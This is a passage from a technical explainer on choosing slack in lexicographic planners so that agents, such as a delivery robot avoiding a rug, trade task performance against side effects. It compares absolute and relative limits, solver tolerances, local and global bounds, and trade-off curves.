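Learned models can be good enough to be useful. In the 2022 study, agents that learned from random queries or strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 samples. Srivastava and colleagues trained models to classify whole trips as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, with accuracy ranging from about 67% for the smallest models to about 93% for the best. But average accuracy is a poor guide to the error in the slack, because mislabeling the harmless route that loses the least performance can double the slack, while many errors on other routes may not affect it.

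Weighted sums are less sensitive than slack to small false alarms. Anand and Saisubramanian use them instead of slack and give the task cost and the learned penalty equal weight. With those weights, routes A, B, C and D score 50, 32, 26 and 32, where lower is better. If a false alarm gives C a mild penalty of 5, its score rises to 31 and the robot still takes C, whereas the slack algorithm would disable it. However, weights do not cap the loss. In Anand and Saisubramanian's navigation test, where the robot could not avoid all side effects, an agent with perfect knowledge of the penalties had an average task cost of 51.4, compared with 36.1 for an agent that ignored them.

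Another remedy is to check the labels that matter most. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that has to turn off a switch but does not know whether it may dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors. The robot treats everything uncertain as forbidden, much as the slack algorithm treats a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues note that its plan may then be worse than necessary, or that there may be no plan it can follow. Asking the user about every object would be tedious, so their method first finds the objects that could affect the best plan. In their example, one box and one door never matter, whatever the user says about the rest. The robot then asks a limited number of questions, chosen to minimise how much worse its plan could be than if it had asked the best possible ones.

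The same approach could help with a computed slack. If the model has disabled C by mistake, the robot could ask about C before accepting a slack of 12, and one answer would bring the slack back to 6. If the model has missed that B is harmful, questions about disabled routes would not reveal the mistake, so the robot would also need to ask about the route it plans to take.

### Why the user returns

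The algorithm has no information about how long the user will wait, so Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user replace a computed slack that is too large. A user who can accept a loss of 3 but not 6 rules out route C, and the robot takes B.

With a correct model and exact solutions, the robot would behave the same way without the algorithm. The computed slack is useful mainly as a way for the user to see how much task performance the robot gives up to keep the rug clean.

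A user who won't accept that loss still has to choose a limit, and the algorithm is little help in choosing one. Its output does not show that a slack of 2 would remove two-thirds of the penalty.

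## Absolute amounts or percentages

A user who has to choose a limit can state it as an amount, such as 2 minutes, or as a percentage of the best achievable result, such as 15%. If C\* is the lowest achievable cost, δ the absolute slack and η the relative slack, the two limits are:

absolute: cost ≤ C\* + δ

relative: cost ≤ C\* + ηC\*

Once the planner has found C\*, it can convert between an absolute slack δ and a percentage η, since δ = ηC\*. The choice matters when someone sets the slack before C\* is known or uses the same number for many tasks. Saisubramanian and colleagues define slack as an absolute amount in the 2022 study, but they set it as a percentage in several of their examples and tests.

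### What each kind of limit holds constant

In the three-route example, the best cost is 20, so a slack of 15% allows a loss of up to 3. The robot may take route B, with a loss of 2, but not route C, with a loss of 6. Now suppose that every delivery includes a further stage elsewhere in the building, which adds 100 to the cost of all three routes. The best cost is now 120 and the slack is 18, so the robot may take C, even though neither the length of the detour around the rug nor the value of the rug has changed. With an absolute slack of 3, the robot would take B in both cases.

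The spare 12 units matter only if the side-effect model is wrong. For example, if the model wrongly flags C as having a side effect, the robot could take the longer clean route D, which loses 12 units.

An absolute amount is suitable when the limit is how long a person can wait. A nurse who can wait two extra minutes for a delivery can do so whether the robot comes from the next room or from another building. A slack of 15% would instead allow a delay of 45 seconds on a five-minute trip and nine minutes on an hour-long one.

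The case for a percentage is strongest when a longer task brings more chances to do damage. On the 20-move street with three puddles, ignoring discounting, the fast trip costs 20 and slowing down for every puddle adds 3, or 15%. A street ten times as long with ten times as many puddles needs a slack of 30, also 15%. With a fixed slack of 3, the car could slow down for only three of the 30 puddles. An operator who wants one setting for trips of every length therefore has good reason to use a percentage.

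A percentage also makes sense to someone who does not know the task's units or usual size. In her 2021 talk, Saisubramanian gives the example of a best value of 10 and a slack of 5, which allows values from 10 to 15. That slack is 50% of the best value. If the best value were 1,000, a slack of 5 would be 0.5%, so a designer who saw only the 5 could not tell whether it was generous.

The choice between an absolute amount and a percentage depends largely on whether the damage is spread along the task or occurs in one place. A robot avoiding a rug by the door needs the same detour however far it has to go afterwards.

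Discounting complicates the case for a percentage. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fast trip's discounted travel time is 12.83 on the 20-move street and just under 20 on the 200-move street, because moves late in the trip count for almost nothing. A slack of 15% is therefore 1.92 on the short street and only 3.00 on the long one. Taking the percentage of the undiscounted travel time instead makes the slack grow in proportion to the trip's length.

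### Where the 15% figure comes from

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested box-pushing layouts where the robot could not avoid all damage. Their algorithm returns no finite slack for such layouts, so they set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost. They chose 15% because the computed slacks for layouts with avoidable damage were typically within that limit. They did not need this fixed percentage in the driving tests, because the car could always avoid splashing by slowing down.

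This is a sensible default for an experiment but a weak basis for a general rule. The computed slacks measure how much task performance the agent must give up to remove all the damage, where that is possible. Where it is impossible, there is no such amount to estimate, and the most useful slack could be 5% or 40%. Even when the damage is avoidable, a round percentage can fall slightly short. On the discounted 20-move street, the car needs a slack of 1.93 to slow down for all three puddles, but 15% gives it only 1.92, so if it always drives the same way, it has to cross one of them fast.

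Another experiment in the same study needed more slack. The car drove on a larger map with potholes, and a person could also change the surroundings, for instance by filling potholes or lowering a speed limit. The slack capped how much worse the car could do its task after such a change. The researchers varied it from 0 to 25% of the best value. At 15%, side effects fell considerably if the person would tolerate at least 15% of the original penalty. At 25%, the car avoided side effects whatever the person's tolerance, so the researchers used 25% in their further driving tests.

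### Negative values, zeros and bonuses

The percentage formula above works for costs, but many planners maximise rewards. Route A, with a cost of 20, then has a value of −20. A designer might want to require "at least 85% of the best value", but 85% of −20 is −17, which is better than the best route can do. No policy qualifies. Raising the slack makes matters worse, since half of −20 is −10. The percentage has to apply to the absolute value:

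V(π) ≥ V\* − η|V\*|

With η = 0.15, the limit is now −23, which allows A and B, as it should.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines relative slack by accepting any action whose value is greater than (1 − η) times the best value in that state. This rule works for positive values but fails for negative ones.

Even with the absolute value in place, a percentage slack applied in every state shrinks as the robot approaches its goal, because it is a percentage of the remaining cost. With 20 units to go, a 15% slack is 3 units, and with 4 units to go it is 0.6. The robot could make a one-unit detour around a rug near the start but not around an identical rug near the end.

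A best value of zero causes a different problem, because any percentage of zero is zero. This can happen by accident, for example if the designer adds a bonus for each delivery that raises the value of every route by the same amount and brings the best value to zero.

| Bonus | Best task value | 15% slack | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 3 | B |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 40 | 20 | 3 | B |
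| 100 | 80 | 12 | C |

The bonus does not change which route is fastest or by how much, but with a percentage slack it determines what happens to the rug. An absolute slack of 3 selects B in every row.

Changing the units, by contrast, can change the robot's choice under an absolute slack but not under a percentage. If the designer switches from minutes to seconds, the costs of the three routes become 1,200, 1,320 and 1,560. A slack of 15% is now 180 seconds, and the robot still takes B. But if the designer doesn't convert an absolute slack of 3 minutes, it becomes 3 seconds, and the robot takes A and drives over the rug.

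Both results follow from replacing every task value V with aV + b, where a is positive. Each policy's loss is a difference between two values, so b cancels and the loss is multiplied by a. An absolute slack must therefore be multiplied by a to permit the same policies as before, whatever b is. A relative slack η allows a loss of η|aV\* + b|, which permits the same policies when b = 0 but generally not otherwise.

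Adding a constant to the reward at every step is safe for an absolute slack only if it raises every policy's value equally. It does so in a task that never ends, where a constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. In a task that ends at a goal, the agent collects the constant more times on a slow route than on a fast one, so the losses change and both absolute and percentage slacks need checking.

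Percentages are useful only for quantities with a natural zero, such as travel time, distance or fuel. A reward total that includes bonuses has no natural zero, so a percentage of it means little.

### Fractions of the best value in reinforcement learning

Some learning methods already keep policies within a fraction of the best value, although their designers did not build them for side effects. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, look for several different ways of doing one task. Each policy must satisfy

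V(π) ≥ αV\*

where α lies between 0 and 1. They give 0.9 as an example, which corresponds to a relative slack of 10%. Among the policies that meet the limit, the agent looks for one that differs from those it has already found. If it instead looked for the one with the lowest side-effect penalty, this would be the slack problem with η = 1 − α.

The formula does not take an absolute value, so it works as intended only if task values are positive. Zahavy and colleagues note that if rewards are never negative, setting α to 0 removes the task requirement. If the best value were −20, setting α to 0 would require a value of at least zero, which no policy could reach.

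*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) uses the same limit. Its simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, to stand on either one, to spread its legs and to stamp, while still scoring well at standing. The best value isn't known in advance, so one policy trains on the task reward alone, and its current value serves as the estimate of V\* for all the others. The limit changes with this estimate during training. If the first policy has reached only 80 when the true best is 100, then α = 0.9 allows a value of 72, which is a loss of 28% rather than 10%. An absolute slack has the same weakness because it is also measured from the estimated best.

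To enforce the limit, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the two rewards and keeps adjusting the weights. It raises the weight on the task reward whenever a policy falls below the limit and lowers it once the policy is back above. The user sets α and doesn't have to choose the weights. A robotics paper, *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023), uses the same limit and calls α the "optimality ratio".

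### Tolerances in optimisation software

The same choice arises in a more general setting in commercial and open-source solvers. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives*, a guide to one such solver, gives the example of a company that may want high profits and few late orders. The solver optimises the objectives in order of priority, and a *tolerance* on each one sets how much the later ones may worsen it. If the task is the first objective and the penalty is the second, a tolerance on the task is a slack, although these tolerances were not designed for side effects.

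Gurobi has an absolute and a relative tolerance for each objective. If the lowest cost is 100 and the absolute tolerance is 20, the second pass considers all solutions that cost 120 or less. The relative tolerance sets the allowed loss as a fraction of |z|, where z is the value the solver reached for the objective, so the allowed loss stays positive when z is negative. By default, the absolute tolerance is one millionth and the relative one is zero, which is close to strict priority.

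Solvers differ in what they do when the user sets both an absolute and a relative tolerance. Gurobi and Google OR-Tools (*ObjectiveParameters Struct Reference*) apply the looser of the two. HiGHS (*Further features*) applies the tighter one, and Xpress (FICO's *Advanced Usage*) adds them together. The table shows the resulting slack for an absolute tolerance of 5 and a relative tolerance of 15%, along with the route the robot would take.

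| Solver | Rule | Best cost 20 | Best cost 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, Google OR-Tools | Larger | 5 (B) | 18 (C) |
| HiGHS | Smaller | 3 (B) | 5 (B) |
| FICO Xpress | Sum | 8 (C) | 23 (C) |

With identical settings, the robot keeps the rug clean under one solver and dirties its corner under another. The solvers' rules are also easy to confuse. In a support thread titled *SetObjectiveN() both tolerances required?*, a Gurobi user wanted a relative tolerance of 20% and worried that an absolute tolerance of almost zero would cancel it. Someone replied that the tolerances can only relax the limit further. In HiGHS, the near-zero absolute tolerance would have cancelled the relative one, as the user feared.

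The solvers also treat signs differently. HiGHS has separate formulas for positive and negative optima. When the optimum is zero, its relative limit leaves no slack, and a large absolute tolerance does not help because the tighter limit applies. The user can turn off the relative limit by setting it to a negative value. Google OR-Tools defines its relative limit as |f − Γ| ≤ tolerance × Γ, where f is the objective's value and Γ is its optimum. Read literally, this condition cannot hold when Γ is negative, even for the best solution.

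A more serious problem arises when an MDP is written as a linear program, as it often is. A linear program has continuous variables, a linear objective and linear constraints. Here the variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Gurobi ignores the relative tolerance for linear programs, so a designer who enters 15% would not get 15% slack. CPLEX also ignores it, according to IBM's *Solving multiple objective problems*, and so does Xpress by default. These solvers keep the first objective near its optimum by fixing some variables at their earlier values, and the absolute tolerance affects only which variables they fix.

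Gurobi suggests adding a dummy yes-or-no variable, which makes the solver treat the problem as an integer program, but the computation then takes much longer. In FICO Xpress, users can turn off the variable-fixing. It may be simplest to solve for the task alone, work out the limit by hand and add it as an ordinary constraint before minimising the penalty.

### Using both

Each way of combining the percentage and the absolute limit protects someone different. Suppose a hospital limits a robot's delay to 15% and 2 minutes. If the smaller limit applies, the robot may be 45 seconds late on a five-minute trip and 2 minutes late on an hour-long one. This protects the person waiting, because both limits hold on every trip. A user who has agreed to "at most 15%" and "at most 2 minutes" would probably expect this.

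If the larger limit applies, the robot may be 2 minutes late on the short trip and 9 minutes late on the long one. This protects whoever would suffer the side effects. On a short trip, 15% may be too little time for even one step around an obstacle, but the fixed amount allows enough. Adding the two limits allows still more time, but the permitted delay then exceeds both figures the user entered.

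The smaller of the two has one flaw, which is that it still falls to zero when the best value is zero. A percentage with a floor and a ceiling avoids this:

δ = min(ceiling, max(floor, η|V\*|))

If the slack is 15% of the trip time, with a floor of 1 minute and a ceiling of 5 minutes, it is 1 minute on a five-minute trip, 3 minutes on a twenty-minute trip and 5 minutes on an hour-long one. The floor leaves room for a short detour on small tasks, and the ceiling limits the wait on large ones. However, the designer has to choose three numbers and convert two of them when switching from minutes to seconds.

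## What the slack guarantees about the task

A user who sets a slack of 6 expects the robot to give up at most 6 units of task performance. The examples so far use a global slack, which limits the expected loss of the whole policy, measured from the start state. A planner can also use a local slack, which limits the loss from each action choice in every state. Either kind can keep the total expected loss within the user's limit, but a local slack small enough to do so can rule out nearly every useful detour.

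### Limiting the loss from each action

The 2015 model by Wray and colleagues uses a local slack. The planner first solves the task alone. For every state s and action a, it computes Q(s, a), the task value of taking a in s and then doing the task as well as possible. The gap of an action is how much worse it is than the best action in the same state:

g(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over all actions a′. The planner discards every action whose gap is larger than the local slack ε, then uses the next objective to choose among the rest.

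The remaining question is how small ε has to be. Let L(s) be the total expected loss of a policy π from state s onwards. It consists of the gap of the action taken now and the loss from the next state s′, which counts for less because of discounting:

L(s) = g(s, π(s)) + γ E[L(s′)]

No gap exceeds ε, so the action taken now loses at most ε, the next one at most γε, the one after that at most γ²ε, and so on. These amounts form a geometric series:

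L(s) ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

If each action may lose at most ε = (1 − γ)δ, the total discounted loss is at most δ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, each action may lose a twentieth of the slack. For a slack of 6, that is 0.3 per action, and a robot that lost 0.3 at every step forever would have a total discounted loss of exactly 6.

The bound holds from every state, not just the initial one. It is also easy to apply, because the planner can solve for one objective at a time with ordinary methods and only has to remove some actions in between.

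### What this costs on the three routes

The bound covers the worst case, in which the agent loses the maximum allowed at every step. The robot in the three-route example makes only one choice, so the whole loss from its detour must fit within the allowance for a single step, which is a twentieth of the slack. Route C has a gap of 6, so the robot can take it only if the slack is at least 120.

| Slack δ | Allowed loss per action | Route with local slack | Route with global slack |
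|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | A | B |
| 6 | 0.3 | A | C |
| 40 | 2 | B | C |
| 120 | 6 | C | C |

The user would have to set the slack to six times the cost of the fastest trip to keep the rug clean, even though the robot would then lose only 6.

Even when the loss is spread over several actions, the local limit can require much more slack than the total loss. On the 20-move street with three puddles, slowing down for all of them loses 1.93 in total. But each slow move has a gap of 1, so the local limit allows it only if the slack is at least 20. The semi-autonomous car earlier took the main road, which is 8 seconds slower than the direct one, because the 10-second slack applied to the whole trip. If the car commits to the main road at a single intersection and γ is 0.95, the local limit requires a slack of 160 seconds.

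The share of the slack that each action may lose shrinks as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, the share is one hundredth. Without discounting (γ = 1), it is zero, which brings back strict priority.

Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax. The simplest way is to set ε = δ, which lets every action lose the full slack. A slack of 6 then allows route C, but the total loss can reach δ/(1 − γ), or 20 times the slack when γ is 0.95. If all 20 cells of the street had puddles, a car with a slack of 1 could slow down in every one and lose 12.83. A designer who knows that at most n choices on any trip will involve a loss can safely set ε to δ/n. With three puddles, this requires a slack of 3 instead of 20.

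Planners still use per-step tolerances without bounding the total loss. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose any action within ε of the best at each step. Its planner works with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, so the losses can add up to ε times the number of steps. Over 200 steps, the horizon in one of the paper's tests, a tolerance of 0.1 could lead to a total loss of as much as 20.

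### Limiting the loss of the whole policy

In *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) found that local slack can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one, as Miura and colleagues report. In the example of the three routes, with a slack of 6, the local limit selects A, which has a penalty of 30, although C has none. If the rug were worth a hundred times more, the robot would still take A, and the difference in penalty would be 3,000.

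Pineda and colleagues' alternative is a series of constrained problems, in which the agent minimises one cost while keeping others below fixed limits. Miura and colleagues restate the algorithm as follows.

1. Start with no limits.
2. Find the policy with the lowest expected cost on the highest-ranked objective, and record that cost.
3. Add a limit for this objective, equal to the recorded cost plus its slack.
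4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next objective, keeping all earlier limits, until none is left. Return the last policy.

For the delivery robot, the algorithm finds a lowest task cost of 20 and sets a limit of 26. It then minimises the penalty among policies whose expected task cost is within that limit, and returns route C. If the algorithm solves each problem in the series exactly, the final policy is the best one the slacks allow.

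In the linear program for each problem, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Some constraints ensure that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, apart from the start and the goal. The slack adds just one more:

Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ C\* + δ

Here c is the task cost of each action, and the sum runs over all states and actions. The constraint limits only the total loss, so the robot can use the whole slack on one choice.

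A plain linear program takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every state, including those the agent would never visit. On search-and-rescue problems with about 88 million states, it solved none of Miura and colleagues' 30 random cases within an hour of processor time and 2 gigabytes of memory. Their own method, which expands only the states that look useful, solved 26 to 28 of the 30 in the same setting, generating a few thousand states on average.

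Miura and colleagues also compared the quality of the policies. They gave the local planner the same slack for each action as the global planner had for the whole trip, so the local limit was looser. In a search-and-rescue problem, the local planner's time and fuel use jumped suddenly as the slack changed, while the global planner traded one for the other more gradually. On one racetrack, the local planner gave up no time to improve the other objectives, but its results on them were not much worse than the global planner's. The practical difference was much smaller than the worst case. These tests don't show how the stricter share of (1 − γ)δ would have performed.

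*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses global slack. For each objective in turn, it keeps the policies whose value is within a tolerance of the best remaining one. For policies with adjustable parameters, it also gives a weaker definition that compares each policy only with similar ones. A policy that meets only this weaker definition may fall short of the best one by more than the slack, because the best policy may not be among those similar ones.

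### Which limit the side-effect experiments used

The published descriptions of the side-effect experiments don't specify whether the slack limit was local or global. In the 2022 study, Saisubramanian and colleagues give the local limit, with its share of (1 − γ)δ, when they introduce the 2015 model. But their definition of slack fits a global limit, and so does their method of computing it at the start state. They used a lexicographic variant of the search algorithm LAO\* for the experiments, but they don't state which limit it enforced. Their May 2020 abstract specifies only that the agent solves the model optimally with the given slack.

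The driving results make it unlikely that the solver enforced the strict local limit. With γ = 0.95, a trip of any length made entirely of fast moves has a discounted cost below 20. The computed slacks were typically within 15% of the task cost, so they would have been below 3, and each action's share would have been below 0.15. Slowing down for a puddle adds 1 to the cost, so the strict limit would have ruled it out. Yet side effects tended to fall as the slack increased. The solver may have enforced a global limit, or it may have let each action lose the full slack, in which case the stated slack did not cap the total loss.

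The distinction also matters for anyone who reuses the computed slack. If a planner applies the local share to the computed slack of 6, the robot drives straight over the rug.

### Choosing by chance

A global slack sometimes works best if the agent randomises. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. Path A has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and path B has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, an agent that always takes the same path has to take A, at a cost of 1 on the second objective. An agent that may randomise can take B 30% of the time, which raises its expected cost on the first objective to 0.3, the most the slack allows, and lowers its expected cost on the second to 0.7.

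The delivery robot can do the same with a slack of 5. If it always takes the same route, it has to take B, with a penalty of 10. If it takes C on 75% of trips and B on the rest, it loses 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 on average, and the expected penalty is 2.5.

But on three trips out of four the robot now loses 6, although the user stated 5. The rug stays much cleaner, which suits a user who meant 5 as an average, but the wait is too long if 5 was the most the user would accept on any trip. Ruling out randomised policies would enforce that limit on the three routes, but it makes planning harder. According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda and colleagues showed that finding the best policy without randomising is NP-hard, so no known method solves all such problems efficiently. Miura and colleagues add that such policies can still be useful when people need to understand what the agent will do.

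Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting, a strict lexicographic order always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, with no randomisation. The same policy is best from every starting state. In constrained problems, the best policy may need to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

They trace the difference to the Independence axiom of decision theory. Someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it if a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option. Slack violates this axiom. With a slack of 5, the robot must choose B over C, because C exceeds the limit. Now suppose a weighted coin assigns B on 25% of trips, whatever the robot chooses. If the robot chooses B for the other trips, the average penalty is 10. If it chooses C, the average penalty is 2.5 and the average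 loss is within the limit. The robot should now choose C, which reverses its preference.

A local slack avoids the reversal because removing the actions with large gaps leaves the planner with an ordinary decision problem, which has a fixed best action in each state. The drawback is that the allowance for each action is too small.

### Does the robot still finish?

Miura and colleagues assume that some policy is certain to reach the goal, and that any policy that might never reach it has an infinite expected cost on the first objective. Under these assumptions, they prove that a slack always leaves at least one policy. The same assumptions ensure that the agent finishes its task, however large the slack.

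The proof is by induction on the number of objectives. With a single objective, an earlier theorem guarantees a best policy that reaches the goal. Suppose this is also true for the first k objectives. Their best policy respects every earlier limit and loses nothing on objective k, so it is still a candidate when the planner adds objective k + 1. The linear program therefore has at least one candidate, and it has a best solution. That solution's expected cost on the first objective is at most the lowest possible cost plus the slack. This total is finite, and a policy that might never reach the goal would have an infinite expected cost, so the solution must reach the goal.

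Discounting can break the second assumption. With γ = 0.95 and a cost of 1 per step, a robot that never moves has a finite total cost of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A 20-move trip has a total cost of 12.83, which is only 7.17 less. If a rug covers the whole floor, so that every way of pushing the box does damage, a robot with a slack of 7.17 would minimise side effects by never starting. A local slack gives no extra protection, because waiting one step adds only 0.3585 to the total cost, a twentieth of 7.17.

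The problem is worse on longer trips, because discounting leaves less difference between arriving late and never arriving. For trips of 40 moves or more, even a slack of 15% lets the robot stand still. If the robot may decide at random before each trip whether to go, a smaller slack lets it skip some of the trips. On the 20-move trip, a slack of 1.92 would let it stay put about 27% of the time.

If some route is clean, the tie-breaking rule keeps the robot from standing still. Standing still costs 20, and any trip that ends after a finite number of one-unit moves costs less, so the robot chooses a clean delivery. If damage is unavoidable, the designer can plan without discounting or add a large cost for not finishing.

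Zhang and colleagues (2025) had to do something similar because their first objective was the largest cost of any single step. Once the agent has incurred a high cost, further steps at or below that cost don't increase the objective, so the agent can circle indefinitely instead of passing a higher-cost point on the way to the goal. They set a limit on the number of steps and a failure cost of 1,000,000 in one test where ordinary steps cost 20.

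### Averages, and errors in the model

The slack limits the expected loss, so a single trip can lose more than the slack even if the robot never randomises. Suppose a fourth route uses a lift. It takes 21 units on nine trips out of ten and 31 on the other, when the lift is busy, so it averages 22. A slack of 2 allows this route, but one trip in ten takes 11 units longer than route A.

A global slack can also concentrate the loss in rare situations. Suppose a door is shut on one trip in 100, and the robot's detour leads past a rug that might take 600 extra units to go around. Without discounting, the average loss is 0.01 × 600 = 6, so a slack of 6 allows it, even though the person waiting on that one trip bears the full 600. With a local slack set to its proper share, the expected loss from the shut door onwards cannot exceed δ, because the bound applies in every state.

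Neither kind of slack enforces a deadline. If a nurse needs a delivery within two minutes of the fastest time, the planner has to limit the probability of a later delivery, or track elapsed time and rule out actions that could miss the deadline. Zhang and colleagues minimise the largest single-step cost, which suits hazards where one bad step matters most. But many small delays can still add up, and their objective is an average over trips.

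The guarantee also depends on the agent's model of the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume in their May 2020 abstract that the model's best policy for the task is also the best one in the real environment. This assumption is plausible for a carefully tested robot, but it covers only the fastest policy. With slack, the robot takes slower routes, which the designer may have tested less. If route C has a heavy door that adds 10 units and is missing from the model, the planned loss is 6 but the actual loss is 16.

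If the designer knows that the model misjudges the task value of any policy by at most m, the real loss is at most δ + 2m, where δ is the slack. This is because the truly best policy may be better than the model predicts by m, and the chosen policy may be worse by m. With a slack of 6 and errors of up to 3, the robot could lose up to 12. To guarantee a real loss of at most 6, the designer would have to set the slack to zero.

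### Replanning and repeated tasks

An agent that learns about side effects after deployment has to plan again, and a global slack doesn't specify how to treat the part it has already used. For example, a robot travels down a corridor with three rugs in a row and discovers each rug only when it reaches it. Each section of the corridor costs 20, going around a rug adds 6, and the slack is 6, with no discounting.

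| Where the robot plans | Lowest remaining cost | Limit with a fresh slack | Slack left if the robot keeps count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rug | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Second rug | 40 | 46 | 0 |
| Third rug | 20 | 26 | 0 |

If the robot gets a fresh slack for each plan, it goes around all three rugs. Each plan stays within its own limit, but the whole trip costs 78 instead of 60, a loss of 30% when the user allowed 10%. If the robot keeps track of the slack it has already used, the trip costs 66, but it drives over the second and third rugs.

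Shakerinava and colleagues describe this dependence on the starting point. A robot that starts at the second rug has a slack of 6 and should go around it, while one that started at the first rug has used its slack and should not, even though both are in the same state.

If the robot gets a fresh slack each time it replans, it can lose more task performance by replanning more often. When it replans after every action, each action may lose up to δ, and the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), as it can when a local limit gives every action the full slack. Under the strict local share, no action loses more than (1 − γ)δ, however often the robot replans and whatever it learns about the rugs, so the total stays within δ as long as the task model is unchanged.

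A planner can combine some of the advantages of both by subtracting each action's gap from the slack as the robot goes. If the remaining slack is δ and the robot takes an action with gap g, the slack for the rest of the trip is

(δ − g) / γ

Dividing by γ compensates for later losses counting less. A robot with a slack of 6 can still use all of it on route C, and replanning doesn't give it any more. But the robot uses its slack on rugs in the order it finds them, so if the first rug is a doormat and the third is an heirloom, the slack is gone before it reaches the heirloom.

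This method deducts from the slack only the time the robot chooses to give up to avoid damage. If a wheel slips and delays the robot by three units of time, the slack doesn't change. The person waiting for the delivery may want that delay counted too. Deducting every delay from the slack would make the delivery arrive sooner after bad luck, but would leave the robot less slack for avoiding the remaining rugs.

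Repeated tasks raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a hospital robot makes 40 deliveries a day, each taking at least 10 minutes, with a slack of 2 minutes per delivery. The fastest possible total is 400 minutes. If the robot uses the full slack every time, it needs 480 minutes, a whole eight-hour shift. When all the requests arrive in the morning and the robot handles them in order, the last delivery can be 80 minutes later than necessary, even though each trip took at most 2 extra minutes.

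The hospital could instead treat the shift as one task with a total slack of, say, 20 minutes. The robot could then use the time where it prevents the most damage. But it might use all 20 minutes on a single delivery, so the nurses would probably want to keep the 2-minute limit on each trip as well.

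## How side effects fall as slack grows, and the case for choosing from that curve

The trade-off curve plots the lowest penalty the agent can achieve at each slack:

P\*(δ) = min P(π) over all policies π with V\* − V(π) ≤ δ

With this curve, a user can see how much damage remains at each level of slack. They can then stop adding slack where losing more task performance would prevent too little further damage.

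### The shape of the curve

More slack never raises the lowest achievable penalty. Every policy that loses at most 2 also loses at most 6, so a planner with the larger slack can still use the best policy under the smaller one. The curve starts at the lowest penalty among the policies that are best for the task, and it ends in a flat stretch where more slack no longer lowers the penalty. If the side effects are avoidable, the flat stretch is at zero and begins at the minimum sufficient slack.

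The curve's shape between its endpoints depends on whether the robot may choose its route at random. The table gives the lowest expected penalty achievable with the three routes in each case.

| Slack | Same route every time | Random choice allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot must follow a fixed route, side effects drop in steps, at slacks of 2 and 6. If it can choose randomly between two routes, the steps become straight slopes.

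The second curve always has diminishing returns. To see why, take any two slacks, δ₁ and δ₂, and the best policy for each. Before each trip, the robot tosses a weighted coin and uses the first policy with probability p and the second otherwise. Its expected loss is at most pδ₁ + (1 − p)δ₂, and its expected penalty is the same mixture of the two penalties. The best policy for the in-between slack must do at least as well:

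P\*(pδ₁ + (1 − p)δ₂) ≤ pP\*(δ₁) + (1 − p)P\*(δ₂)

The curve is therefore convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between any two of its points. A falling convex curve never gets steeper. In the three-route example, the curve falls by 10 points per unit of slack at first and by 2.5 after that. In the two-path example by Miura and colleagues, the curve is a straight line, 1 − δ, so each unit of slack reduces the penalty by the same amount until the penalty reaches zero.

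Returns diminish because the planner first uses slack where it prevents the most damage per unit of slack. For the car that crosses five puddles, two of them near pedestrians, the penalty falls from 35 to 25, 15, 10, 5 and 0 as the slack rises from 0 to 5. The car can reach these values without randomising, and on a long trip with many small choices, the steps between values may be so small that randomising hardly matters.

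With only a few fixed routes, later units of slack can remove more of the penalty than earlier ones. If route B had a penalty of 28 instead of 10, the first 2 units of slack would remove only 1 point each, and the next 4 would remove 7 each. A user who stopped at the first disappointing step would leave the robot on route A and never learn that 4 more units would keep the rug clean. Users therefore need to see the whole curve before they stop.

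### The case for letting the user choose from it

For the delivery robot, the curve reduces to three options. The robot can take 20 minutes and drive straight over the rug, take 22 minutes and cross one corner, or take 26 minutes and leave the rug clean. Most people could choose between these at once, though they might have no idea how much slack the robot should have.

Choosing from the curve also avoids the main weakness of the computed slack, which gives up as much task performance as full avoidance requires, regardless of how much the last bit of damage matters. The owner of a doormat can choose 22 minutes and the owner of an heirloom can choose 26, and the planner needs to run only once for both.

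A user who picks from the menu also depends less on the exact penalties. If the penalties were 3,000, 0.1 and 0 instead of 30, 10 and 0, the same three routes would appear in the same order. The user could still judge the damage from its description, "over one corner", and ignore the number. With the original penalties, stopping at route B implies that avoiding a point of penalty is worth between 0.1 and 0.4 units of time to the user, but the user doesn't have to state that value in advance.

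Choosing from the curve probably also fits how people think about mild harm. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict rankings suit only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. For example, someone who would wait two minutes to save most of a rug, but not another four to save its corner, is trading time against damage to the rug.

Planning with several objectives has long had a similar approach, which is to compute the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without making another worse. Miura and colleagues describe this as the option for people who cannot settle the trade-off beforehand, since the planner returns a set of policies and the user picks one. With one task and one penalty, the Pareto front contains the same choices as the trade-off curve.

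### Objections and replies

#### Computing the curve takes longer

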